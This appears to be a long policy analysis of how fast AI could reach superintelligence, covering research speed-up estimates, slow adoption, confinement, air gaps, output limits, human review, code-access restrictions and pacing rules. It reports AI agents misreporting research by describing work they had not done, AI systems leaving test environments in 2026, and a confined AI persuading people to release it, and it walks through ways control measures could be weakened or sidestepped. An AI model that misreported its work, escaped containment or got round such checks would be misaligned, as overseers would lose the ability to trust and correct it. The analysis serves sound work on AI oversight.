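| OpenAI | 46% of research tasks of two to four hours given to agents | 1.85 times, on those tasks |
| Google DeepMind | About 12% of code changes | 1.14 times, on code changes |

None of these is close to ten. For Cotra's figure to be right, AI would also have to make Anthropic's employees more than seven times as fast at the other 74% of their work. That is conceivable for coding but much harder to believe for deciding which results to trust. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early "signs of life".

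The companies' figures also share two gaps. No developer has published a trial that randomly assigned some teams to work without the latest AI, so all estimates of AI's contribution depend on a model or on someone's judgement. The developers also haven't measured how much AI speeds up the open-ended parts of research, such as choosing a promising direction or abandoning a bad one. Benchmarks, merged code and completed tasks mostly cover work with checkable results.

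The most important missing measurement for predicting takeoff is how the speed-up changes as AI improves. A company could estimate this by repeating METR's comparison with each new model while holding research compute constant, or at least publishing how much compute it used. If each equal gain in capability increased the pace of research by more than the last, the case for expecting superintelligence within a year or two would be much stronger. If the pace stayed near double while the models kept improving, AI would mostly be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as it may already be doing at Google DeepMind.

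## Whether slow adoption outside the laboratory delays superintelligence: the normal-technology view

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready. Hospitals, courts and factories take far longer, because they have to test a new technology, retrain staff and sometimes wait for the law to change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect this slow adoption to set the pace of AI's effects. It came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and many people treat the two works as opposite ends of the debate.

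### From invention to diffusion

By calling AI a "normal" technology, Narayanan and Kapoor mean that it has to go through the same stages as earlier technologies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still have large effects. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People and firms then decide whether to use those products. Finally, organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them, which economists call diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor see speed limits at every stage and expect the most important effects to take decades.

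Early use is easy to mistake for diffusion. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan points out that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Institutions can also put off changes that would obviously help them. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor founded a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani and restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than capability will. In their view, many AI chief executives ignore these limits because they expect superintelligence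 to remove them. They think some of the industry's strongest critics concentrate on slowing capabilities because they share that expectation.

### Late effects and late superintelligence

Slow adoption could delay AI's effects on the world or delay superintelligence itself. People often merge these claims, and Narayanan and Kapoor have made both. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they predicted that AI's effects would be gradual even if capabilities advanced rapidly. They also wrote that recursive self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome the external bottlenecks to "building and deploying powerful AI systems".

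Bottlenecks to deployment support only the claim that AI's effects will arrive slowly. If hospitals take ten years to adopt an AI system, patients benefit late, but the developer can build several better systems in the meantime. Slow adoption delays superintelligence only if it deprives developers of something they need for their research.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson distinguishes a "capabilities takeoff", which is how quickly AI improves around the level of AGI, from an "impact takeoff", which is how quickly AI's effect on a particular field grows. He notes that deployment decisions and bottlenecks affect the impact takeoff much more. The interval from AGI to superintelligence is a capabilities takeoff, and it could last a year even if the impact takeoff lasted thirty. The impact takeoff could also be shorter than the capabilities takeoff,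 if regulations held AI back for years and then gave way all at once.

Driverless cars show how long a technology's effects can lag behind its development. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, and in over 270 million driverless miles they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Yet regulators and unusual road conditions still limit where the cars can go. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered an area closed for construction.

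Narayanan and Kapoor also use driverless cars to argue that adoption limits progress in the technology itself. In their account, AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so developers must wait for people to use each version before they can build a much better one. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, contrasts Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's technology took about twenty years to develop because its engineers had to learn from careful trials on real roads.

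Whether slow adoption delays superintelligence therefore depends largely on whether AI research is more like chess or more like driving. GovAI thinks AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that researchers can use its products almost immediately. A company that finds a better training method can use it to build AI that helps with further research, without waiting for a hospital or a regulator to adopt it.

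### What a developer needs from outside

Even so, no AI company is self-sufficient. No developer has tested how long its research could continue if one outside input stopped while it kept its existing staff, electricity and chips, so the table gives rough inferences.

| Input from outside | How long AI research could continue without it |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Months on savings, or a year or more with willing investors |
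| New chips | Several years, though progress could slow much sooner |
| Fresh human data | Until about 2028 at the current pace, and longer where computers can check the answers |
| Physical experiments | Indefinitely for software, but not for making better chips |
| Customers' feedback | Perhaps a year or more for AI that does AI research, much less for many consumer products |

Revenue is the most direct link between adoption and research. At its recent rate of spending on compute and infrastructure, Anthropic would need almost $40 billion to cover a year without customers, excluding salaries. Investors might provide that for a year, but probably not for five. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that, over time, companies have to justify their spending on frontier models partly by getting them deployed across the economy.

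But slow adoption is more likely to stop revenue from growing than to end it. If spending on AI hardware levelled off as a result, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 from better hardware times 3 from better algorithms) instead of about elevenfold, based on the growth factors that Genewein and colleagues use. A thousandfold increase would then take 4.6 years instead of just under three. Slow adoption could therefore add more than a year and a half to a takeoff that depends on rising investment, but it would have little time to affect a software-driven explosion that lasted only months.

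A software-driven intelligence explosion could also happen without new chips, unless experiments ran short of compute. A developer with fewer customers would have more of its existing chips left for research.

Data is harder to judge because different fields need different kinds. GovAI cites a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers already get around this shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers pass a check. AI research suits the same method, since an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves, using chips but no physical laboratory or human volunteers.

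Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise customers' feedback more than any other input. Developers can partly replace it with feedback from their own employees, who use the models all day and can report what goes wrong. Employees are a good source of feedback on AI that writes code or designs experiments, but a poor one on AI that advises farmers, whose problems they may never have encountered.

### Can practice in the laboratory replace practice in the world?

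Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), identified this as one of their main disagreements. Cotra worried that companies would put most of their effort into AI that speeds up AI research and sell just enough products to keep investors interested. Such an AI might learn general skills from games, code, simulations and its work inside the company. It would then need little practice in other jobs.

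In her illustration, an AI that has made ten million attempts at video games needs only ten thousand real-world examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. The company could get ten thousand examples without widespread adoption. If it hired 200 lawyers and each produced one worked example every working day, it would have enough in about ten weeks. Ten million would take 200 years at that rate, so the company would have to collect them from a large number of customers.

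Narayanan thought companies would need to learn much more from deployment than Cotra expected. He pointed out that an AI's mistakes do less harm when it researches a topic than when it shops or books flights. He also thought companies had already put much more effort into products than they had hoped to.

But he said that if a developer could produce a real-world skill mostly in the laboratory, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that would count strongly against his view. So would evidence that AI companies were rapidly letting AI make decisions across their own operations, including decisions about purchasing and large sums of money.

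Anthropic has since found that its AI does about a quarter of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision, which is substantial but well short of running the company. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were planning regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning of such self-improvement.

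### Freelance projects and open-ended research

AI has improved quickly at real paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects from 358 freelancers. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder, or $600 each on average. People compare each result with a paid professional's and count how often the AI's work is at least as good.

The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 managed it on 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, though some of the rise came from better software tools around the models.

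This weakens the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay that AI's test scores are weak evidence of how well it can do professional work. The index uses actual professional projects, and scores on it have risen very fast. But the index measures whether AI could have done a project, and clients may still prefer to hire a person, so a score of 41.3% is compatible with slow adoption. Most of the projects are also much smaller than a job, which includes deciding what to work on and remembering what happened last month.

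In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on work closer to a whole job, using tasks drawn from its own research, and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on average, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

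Results on AI research itself are similar. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique as useful as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the published technique's improvement. The comparison was hard because it involved a single idea that had already succeeded, and most human researchers given the same assignment might have failed too.

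In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested AI models on 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers. They measured how much of the distance between a working baseline and the best possible score each model covered. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average of 29.7%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks involving the initial training of models. Some of these percentages may understate how well the models did, because the best possible score is sometimes zero error. No language model could reach that when predicting ordinary text, because what people write isn't fully predictable.

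Agents also have trouble reporting their research honestly. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026) had nine agents write a total of 135 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who proposed the topics, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

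Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones, and these results are mostly consistent with that. They are good evidence that AI can't yet run the whole improvement loop by itself, but weaker evidence that slow adoption is the reason. AI companies routinely do open-ended research, and their staff can judge which ideas worked and which papers misreported the results. If agents need more practice at this, companies can provide it without waiting for law firms or hospitals to change how they work.

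### Where the answers come slowly

Biology is different, because a computer often can't check whether an idea is right. Cells take time to grow, diseases take time to develop, and a drug can look promising in every early test and still fail in patients. GovAI expects progress in biology to depend more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. *Lab vs. Life* quotes an example from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

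The need for real-world experiments could delay superintelligence, because AI would have to far exceed the experts in fields like biology as well as in AI research. If AI can learn excellent biological judgement from existing papers and data, it won't have to wait for new experiments. But if it needs thousands of new results to learn which hypotheses are worth testing, it could surpass every AI researcher years before it surpasses every biologist. It could still improve its own software during those years.

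Some fields may also leave less room to surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten leading AI forecasters have since matched ten professionals, after trailing by 20 points per question in spring 2025. We would expect a tie if both had reached that limit, but also if AI were about to overtake the professionals. Either way, a limit on forecasting elections wouldn't imply a limit on designing algorithms.

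Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, proposes a measure of takeoff that includes these delays: how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into each year after AI automated all of scientists' intellectual work. People who expect a fast takeoff think centuries of progress could follow within months or even days. In her "slow" version, AI still transforms the world within a few years, because it also automates the physical work behind better AI. She suspects many sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or just to keep it from slowing down.

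Slow testing might keep medicine from advancing as quickly as the fast view predicts. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test in patients, and AI makes discovery a hundred times as fast. Discovery now takes about two weeks, but the drug still takes about six years to arrive, instead of ten. AI could also design a hundred times as many drugs, but hospitals would then need far more patients for trials. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to know whether computer simulations and changes to regulation could make testing faster. Halving the trial time would save another three years, far more than the two weeks that faster discovery could still save.

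## What isolation, limited inputs and outputs, and restricted code access would slow down

Slow adoption can unintentionally leave an AI developer short of money, data or feedback. Governments or developers could also cut off some of these on purpose. They could disconnect an AI system from the internet, limit its inputs and outputs, or keep it away from the code that produces better AI. People first proposed these restrictions to keep AI under control, and any slowdown was mostly a by-product.

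Suppose a developer's own data centre runs a million AI researchers, each about as good as a human expert. They think of ways to improve the company's model, write the code, run experiments, decide which changes to keep and train a better model, which then takes over the research. The company's human staff would need 100 weeks to produce a new generation of the model this way. The AI researchers need five, so they are 20 times as fast. These numbers are invented, and calculations that use them are only illustrations. The first calculations also leave out the months that a large training run can take.

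### Chalmers and Bostrom on confinement

In a 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion and its consequences, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested creating the first human-level systems inside a simulated world, where people could study them before giving them access to the real one. A perfectly "leakproof" simulation would let nothing out and no information about people in. Chalmers thought nobody could achieve this, because observing a system lets information out, and a superintelligence that could talk to its observers would probably persuade them to release it. But he thought imperfect confinement might hold early systems for a while.

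Chalmers also noted that an AI inside a simulation can run no faster than the computer behind it, and people can slow that computer down. He added that if the AI's "brain" runs outside the simulated world, the AI will find it harder to examine and improve itself, which is an early version of restricting access to code. But he thought systems inside the simulation might still build better ones, cycle after cycle, until one was superintelligent. To slow this process, he suggested giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next.

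Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls confinement "boxing", which the technology-ethics institute IEET describes as limiting the information a system receives and the actions it can take. In physical boxing, the system is kept in a container and can affect the world only through a few chosen devices. Bostrom also considers "stunting", which limits a system's abilities or knowledge, and "tripwires", which shut it down if it does something alarming. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading guide to the book, comments that these methods "seem to just stall a superintelligence". Stalling is enough for a policy meant to lengthen takeoff, though it would be a serious weakness in a plan for permanent safety.

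### Disconnecting the data centre

An air gap is a physical separation between a computer network and the internet. In September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI and 21 co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposed that policymakers consider requiring one for "certain evaluations or deployments" of AI systems that automate AI research. GovAI's summary of the paper goes further and suggests requiring AI research in general to take place in isolated environments.

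The purpose of the proposal is security. Chan and his co-authors want to stop anyone from stealing research results or a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They also want to contain AI systems that try to escape human control. In 2026, AI systems did leave the environments where developers were testing them. To control speed, the paper suggests a separate limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period.

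Disconnecting the imagined data centre would not interrupt the improvement loop, because the AI researchers, their code, their experiments and their chips are all in the same building and can still communicate with one another. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft design for an air-gapped network that supports training, experiments and internal deployment. Security Level 5, or SL5, is the top of a scale from the research organisation RAND and means protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The design is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. A developer that followed it could, in principle, go from AGI to superintelligence without reconnecting.

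Isolation would still delay the developer's access to new outside data. The developer could store a copy of the web, the scientific literature and public code before disconnecting, but Thiergart and colleagues require any later data to wait in a separate area until automated checks and human reviewers have passed it. The delay matters less for AI research than for most fields, because AI researchers can produce their own data by running experiments. The developer would also learn of its competitors' newest ideas a few days or weeks late.

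A company would also lose access to outside software, and research code depends on many free packages, some of them maintained by volunteers. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that if the company wrote its own replacements, they would tend to contain more undiscovered flaws than popular public tools, because fewer people would have used them. A million AI researchers could rewrite the tools quickly, but testing them well enough to satisfy a security team would probably take longer.

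The largest loss could be computing power. If half of the developer's chips were in rented data centres that the air gap excluded, it would have half as many AI researchers and half as much compute for experiments. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, halving both would halve the pace, so each generation would take ten weeks instead of five. A developer would avoid this loss if it owned all its chips and kept them in one place.

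Using several sites together is harder. Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted links between buildings, but they keep the weights in "enclaves", each within a single facility, and limit how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. A speculative alternative is for sites to train separately and exchange updates daily on drives carried between them. If that didn't work, a developer with four equal sites could use only a quarter of its chips for any one training run, though the other sites could still run experiments.

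An isolated model couldn't serve customers. The developer would lose revenue, but it could use the freed chips to run more AI researchers, so research might go faster for a while. It could also keep selling an older model from a separate, connected data centre. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as research becomes automated, frontier models will be worth more to their developers for internal research than for sale.

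### What high security costs in speed

Most published estimates describe this slowdown without giving a percentage. The Apollo Research member's post argues that security against states would slow research "a lot". Researchers would wait for permission to run experiments or use tools, and they might be unable to export large results in case these revealed something about the weights. They would also have fewer colleagues to talk to and see fewer results from other teams. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt doubted that any company could reach the top level of security within four years, particularly without "a crippling tax on productivity".

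A partial disconnection might slow progress much less. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company makes its 10-terabyte model hard to steal by closing many of the fast connections out of its data centres, with little effect on progress. This protects the weights against ordinary state operations for a few months, a much lower standard than SL5.

Many of the drawbacks described in the Apollo Research member's post affect human researchers, and they should shrink as AI takes over the work. An AI researcher doesn't need the internet to ask a colleague for help if a million colleagues are on the same network. Morale and office gossip also stop mattering. But waiting for a person's approval would slow research more, because a team that works 20 times as fast as people loses 20 days of human-speed progress for each day it waits. The post mentions an even larger drawback: security rules may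 forbid researchers to use the newest models because nobody trusts them yet. If those models were doing all the research, such a rule would exclude the whole workforce.

Preparing the facilities could take longer than any of these everyday delays. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, estimated that a company with top-priority government help would need about 12 months to go from security against criminals and insiders to security against the most capable states. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) expects full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, and suggests starting with small pilots that can run models but not do their initial training.

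A law that required SL5 before such facilities existed would therefore stop automated research until someone built them. In the imagined case, a year's wait is long enough for ten generations. The same law would cause a much shorter delay if the facilities already existed, and the task force behind the draft standard wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo likewise recommends developing the tools in advance, which he says does not in itself slow AI progress. So preparing early makes high security quicker to adopt, but also removes most of the delay it would impose on superintelligence. Unplugging an ordinary data centre takes much less time either way, but provides much less security.

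### What people have time to read

Limits on outputs can also protect a model against theft. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that restricts how fast data can leave the enclave where the weights are. At one megabyte a second, copying a 10-terabyte model would take about 116 days, so someone would probably notice the theft before it was complete.

But this limit, which blocks theft for almost four months, hardly restricts research reports. A megabyte holds about 170,000 words of plain text, and someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000. In one day, the connection could therefore carry enough text to keep 120,000 people reading for eight hours.

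Output limits slow the loop much more if people have to read and approve the AI's work before anyone acts on it, and the slowdown grows with the amount they have to read. If each of the million AI researchers produces 500,000 tokens a day, which GovAI equates with a researcher's working day, together they write about 375 billion words a day. Reading all of it would take more than three million people. If each AI researcher instead submitted a 100-word daily summary, about 830 people could read all the summaries.

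High security makes the shortage of human reviewers worse. Dean forecast that a leading US company would cut the number of employees with access to its latest algorithmic secrets from about 2,000 to about 100. If only those 100 people could review the AI's work, together they would have time to read 12 words a day from each of the million AI researchers.

The effect on speed follows from a simple formula. If a share *h* of the original work stays at human speed and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, then

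time per generation = 100 weeks × [*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*]

Suppose a project takes people 100 weeks, and people must still do a tenth of the work, such as reading results and deciding which changes to keep. At 20 times human speed, AI does the other 90 weeks of work in 4.5 weeks, so the project takes 14.5 weeks. Even if AI were infinitely fast, the project would still take 10 weeks, so AI can never make it more than ten times faster.

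| Share of the work at human speed | Weeks per generation, AI 20 times as fast | Weeks per generation, AI 1,000 times as fast | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5 | 50.1 | 2 times |
| 20% | 24 | 20.1 | 5 times |
| 10% | 14.5 | 10.1 | 10 times |
| 5% | 9.8 | 5.1 | 20 times |
| 1% | 6 | 1.1 | 100 times |
| 0% | 5 | 0.1 | No limit |

Human review matters most when AIs are speeding up their own development. Suppose superintelligence requires ten generations of AI researchers, each twice as fast as the last. Without review, the generations take 5 weeks, 2.5 weeks, 1.25 weeks and so on, for a total of about 10 weeks. If review keeps a tenth of the work at human speed, that part alone takes 10 weeks per generation, and all ten generations take 109 weeks, or just over two years.

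That example ignores other delays. If each generation also needs a 12-week training run, the totals become 130 weeks without review and 229 with it, so review now makes takeoff less than twice as long. If people could do their 10 weeks of reading during the training run, review would add almost nothing. A rule meant to slow the loop would therefore have to require people to finish reading before training starts.

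The ceiling also assumes that the human part can't go faster. Reading is fairly easy to divide, so ten times as many reviewers might finish ten weeks of reading in one. Discussing the results and making a decision are harder to divide, so a handful of meetings might eventually become the part that limits speed. AI could also summarise its own work for the reviewers. Each summary reduces the share of the work done at human speed, so review slows progress less, even though a person still approves every change.

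The delay also depends on whether the rule applies to each model or each change. If the law required ten weeks of review for each new model, the developer could build fewer models and change more in each. Five generations that each quadruple software efficiency produce the same thousandfold gain as ten that each double it, with half as many reviews. Requiring a fixed amount of human reading for each change would close this loophole, though the developer would then look for single changes with large effects.

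Limits on inputs would do less to slow an AI workforce that already exists. Chalmers wanted to keep information about people, including human writing, away from a confined system because the system could use it to learn how to manipulate them. Today's language models learn most of what they know from human writing, so enforcing this limit strictly would stop developers from building the AI researchers. Once the models have been trained, developers can restrict only new material, and people couldn't read all of it. A dataset of a trillion words would take 1,000 readers about 23 years without a day off, so they would have to check samples and leave the rest to software. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably detect harmful data that a skilled opponent has disguised.

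### Four degrees of access to code

Restricting access to code affects the self-improvement loop most directly, because AI improves itself only when its work changes the next system. The relevant code includes the training software, the model's weights and the "harness", the software that gives the model tools and instructions. An AI that can't change any of these may still produce excellent research, but it can't build its successor unless someone else applies the research.

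Restricting access to AI code does more than an air gap to lengthen a short takeoff, because it can stop the software feedback loops, which are much faster than the hardware ones. Ord's list of possible loops includes four that happen inside the data centre, where an air gap doesn't stop them. AI could make the initial training of its successor cheaper, use that training to make the successor more capable, fine-tune its own weights, or modify its harness. AI could also help to design chips or improve the processes for making them. An air gap hinders this work because chip factories are outside the data centre, but a restriction on AI code doesn't affect it.

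Access can be partial. Chalmers imagined people removing the barriers gradually, first allowing limited communication and only later giving AI systems access to their own code. The table compares four degrees of access at the imagined developer. The shares of human work are invented, like the rest of the example.

| AI's access to code | What people still do | Weeks per generation | Speed relative to human staff |
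|---|---|---|---|
| None | All AI research (100%) | 100 | 1 times |
| Advice only | Choose, write and test every change (40%) | 43 | 2.3 times |
| Changes under human review | Read and approve every change (10%) | 14.5 | 6.9 times |
| Free | Nothing | 5 | 20 times |

If AIs have no code access, the developer gives up all the benefits of automated research, though it could still use the million AI workers for medical research or sell their services. AI already writes most of the code at leading developers, so this would be a drastic change, and imposing it today would probably make progress slower than it is now. The restriction is close to a legal ban on recursive self-improvement.

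Restricting an AI to giving advice might slow development very little, because the advice could be a finished program with instructions for running it. The figure of 2.3 times is for a case in which people take an idea from the AI and then write and test the code themselves. If they only copied the AI's program into the training system and ran it, the developer could truthfully claim that its AI had no direct access to the code, but people might be doing only 1% of the original work. Each generation would then take about six weeks, only slightly longer than with free access.

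Even without any code, an AI's advice could greatly speed up research. RAND notes that algorithmic insights are much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. These insights can also be very short. Dean measures how well a company protects its secrets by the most useful 10 kilobytes of information from the past month, which is about 1,700 words, or seven minutes of reading. If the AI's advice were that valuable, limiting the amount it could give would hardly help.

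AI models, rather than people, might apply the advice. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a powerful model inside the enclave could send out high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models elsewhere on the secure network would then carry out. This is sensible security because the weights stay in the enclave, but it would do almost nothing to slow progress, since the weaker models can do the work that was supposed to take people 40 weeks. An advice-only rule needs to specify who may act on the advice and how much of the work they must do themselves.

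Bostrom considered a similar system, the "oracle", which only answers questions. According to *Superintelligence 15*, another part of the reading guide, anyone able to make a good oracle could probably also make a generally capable AI. The restriction therefore depends on people continuing to choose not to build or release the less limited version.

Human review of changes might be the most practical compromise, because companies already review code. Its effect depends on the number of reviewers. Suppose a new generation of AI requires changing a million lines of code, and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. The review would take 5,000 hours, or five weeks for 25 people working 40 hours a week. If the AI researchers later produce ten times as much code, the same 25 people would need 50 weeks. Faster AI would then no longer speed up progress unless the company hired more reviewers,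 trained its AI to make fewer and better changes, or let people read less carefully.

### If rivals don't accept the limits

The most obvious objection is that a developer that slows itself down will lose to one that doesn't. When Chalmers discussed an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would be unlikely to prevent one, because a foreign power might then start one first. Nevo similarly argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other market leaders don't do the same.

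Suppose that in the imagined case the leading developer has a rival 26 weeks behind it, superintelligence takes ten generations, and the AI researchers stay at 20 times human speed. With no restrictions, the leader finishes after 50 weeks. If only the leader has people do a tenth of the work, it finishes after 145 weeks, but the rival finishes after 76. The restriction therefore delays the first superintelligence by only 26 weeks, the length of the leader's lead. If both developers accept the restriction, the delay is 95 weeks.

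So the objection is largely right about a developer acting alone, although 26 weeks would still be a useful delay in a 50-week takeoff. In their post, the Apollo Research member expects other developers to be less than a year behind the first company to build AGI. If so, a single company could gain several months of delay, but probably not several years. The calculation also assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. A rival that had been copying the leader's methods would slow down as well.

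An air gap could help here even though it barely slows the company that adopts it. If the rival stole the leader's model at the start, it would have no lead to make up and would reach superintelligence in 50 weeks, however carefully the leader proceeded. Better security would preserve the leader's 26-week lead. Isolation and human review could therefore lengthen takeoff more together than either would alone, provided the secure site has enough reviewers.

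### Pressure to relax the limits

Restrictions also slow research by a larger factor as AI improves. When the AI researchers are 20 times as fast as people, reducing the human share of the work from 10% to 1% speeds up the whole process about two and a half times. When they are 1,000 times as fast, the same change speeds it up nine times. People are therefore most tempted to skip reading the AI's work when that reading slows AI progress the most.

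Chalmers expected a confined AI to describe all the good it could do if people let it out, such as curing diseases and ending poverty. Even without an AI's arguments, a developer's investors, customers and staff would see how much faster the developer could go with fewer restrictions. The Apollo Research member's post predicts that employees under strict security would flood the security team with requests for exceptions, each of which might be reasonable. A reviewer could also follow a code review rule on paper by approving 500 changes a day without reading them.

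This pressure affects some restrictions more than others. Inspectors can check whether a building has an internet connection, and companies and governments have their own reasons to keep secrets from rivals. Outsiders can't easily tell how carefully someone read a page, or whether an engineer understood the program they copied, and slowing down for review doesn't help a developer keep secrets. The air gap is therefore the restriction most likely to last, but it barely slows the software loop. Human review and limits on code access could add years to a fast takeoff, but only if someone outside the company can check how much of the work people are doing.

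## Rules that set the speed directly: pacing limits, compute caps and bans

Unlike air gaps and limits on code access, pacing rules are meant to control speed by limiting how fast AI capabilities, or the inputs behind them, may grow. Support for them spread in the second half of 2026. The AI Futures Project reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei 2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026).

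### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

Gan's economic model shows what such rules could do to the length of AI development. It divides a developer's compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability is an index, *F*, that runs from 0, when AI can do all of a company's coding, to 1, when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of that climb comes before the interval from AGI to superintelligence. The index rises at the rate

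dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here *K* is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research, normally half. φ(F) is how productive the developer's best AI is at research, and it rises tenfold over the climb. Because of the square root, four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. Without rules, the climb takes 18 months.

In this model, a regulator can commit to two kinds of limit. A risk ceiling caps the monthly chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. A deadline caps how many months late any level of capability may arrive, so that a foreign rival can't overtake. Gan sets the deadline at 12 months, so the climb in capability may last at most 30 months.

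Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main scenario, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling without new safety knowledge. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer puts every chip into safety research, so the minimum is 17.2 months. That fits within 30 months, but it wouldn't if safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. The regulator then couldn't keep both promises under any rule.

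Gan proposes that the developer spend a year using all its compute for safety research, then follow its original development path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level, a delay of 7.5 months is enough.

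A regulator that keeps the ceiling but drops the deadline doesn't know how long development will take. The ceiling delays development by up to 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it. Rules that fix how developers use their compute set the dates but leave the risk uncertain.

Most of the scenario's inputs come from the AI Futures Project's invented example, and Gan assumes that developers obey the rules. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing rules but not for predicting how long any rule would delay AI.

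### The same 18 months under different rules

The AI Futures Project suggests four options for the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. The government could instead require them to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. It could also bar them from using a model for AI research until nine months after the model finished training. Or it could cap each company's risk, perhaps at 1% a month.

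The table applies some of these rules and a few others to Gan's equation. Each rule starts when the climb begins unless the table gives another date.

| Rule | Length of the climb |
|---|---|
| No rule | 18 months |
| New models wait 14 days before helping with research | Just under 19 months |
| New models wait 60 to 90 days | About 21 months |
| New models wait nine months | 26 months |
| 12-month pause at the start | 23 months |
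| 12-month pause from month 15 | 29 months |
| Total compute stops growing | 32 months |
| Capability research gets 5% of compute instead of 50% | 33 months |
| Total compute stops growing and capability research gets 5% | 100 months |

A one-year pause at human level delays superintelligence by only five months. The developer keeps adding chips during the pause, so it resumes with four times as many and makes up most of the lost time. A later pause causes a longer delay because less work remains for the extra chips to speed up.

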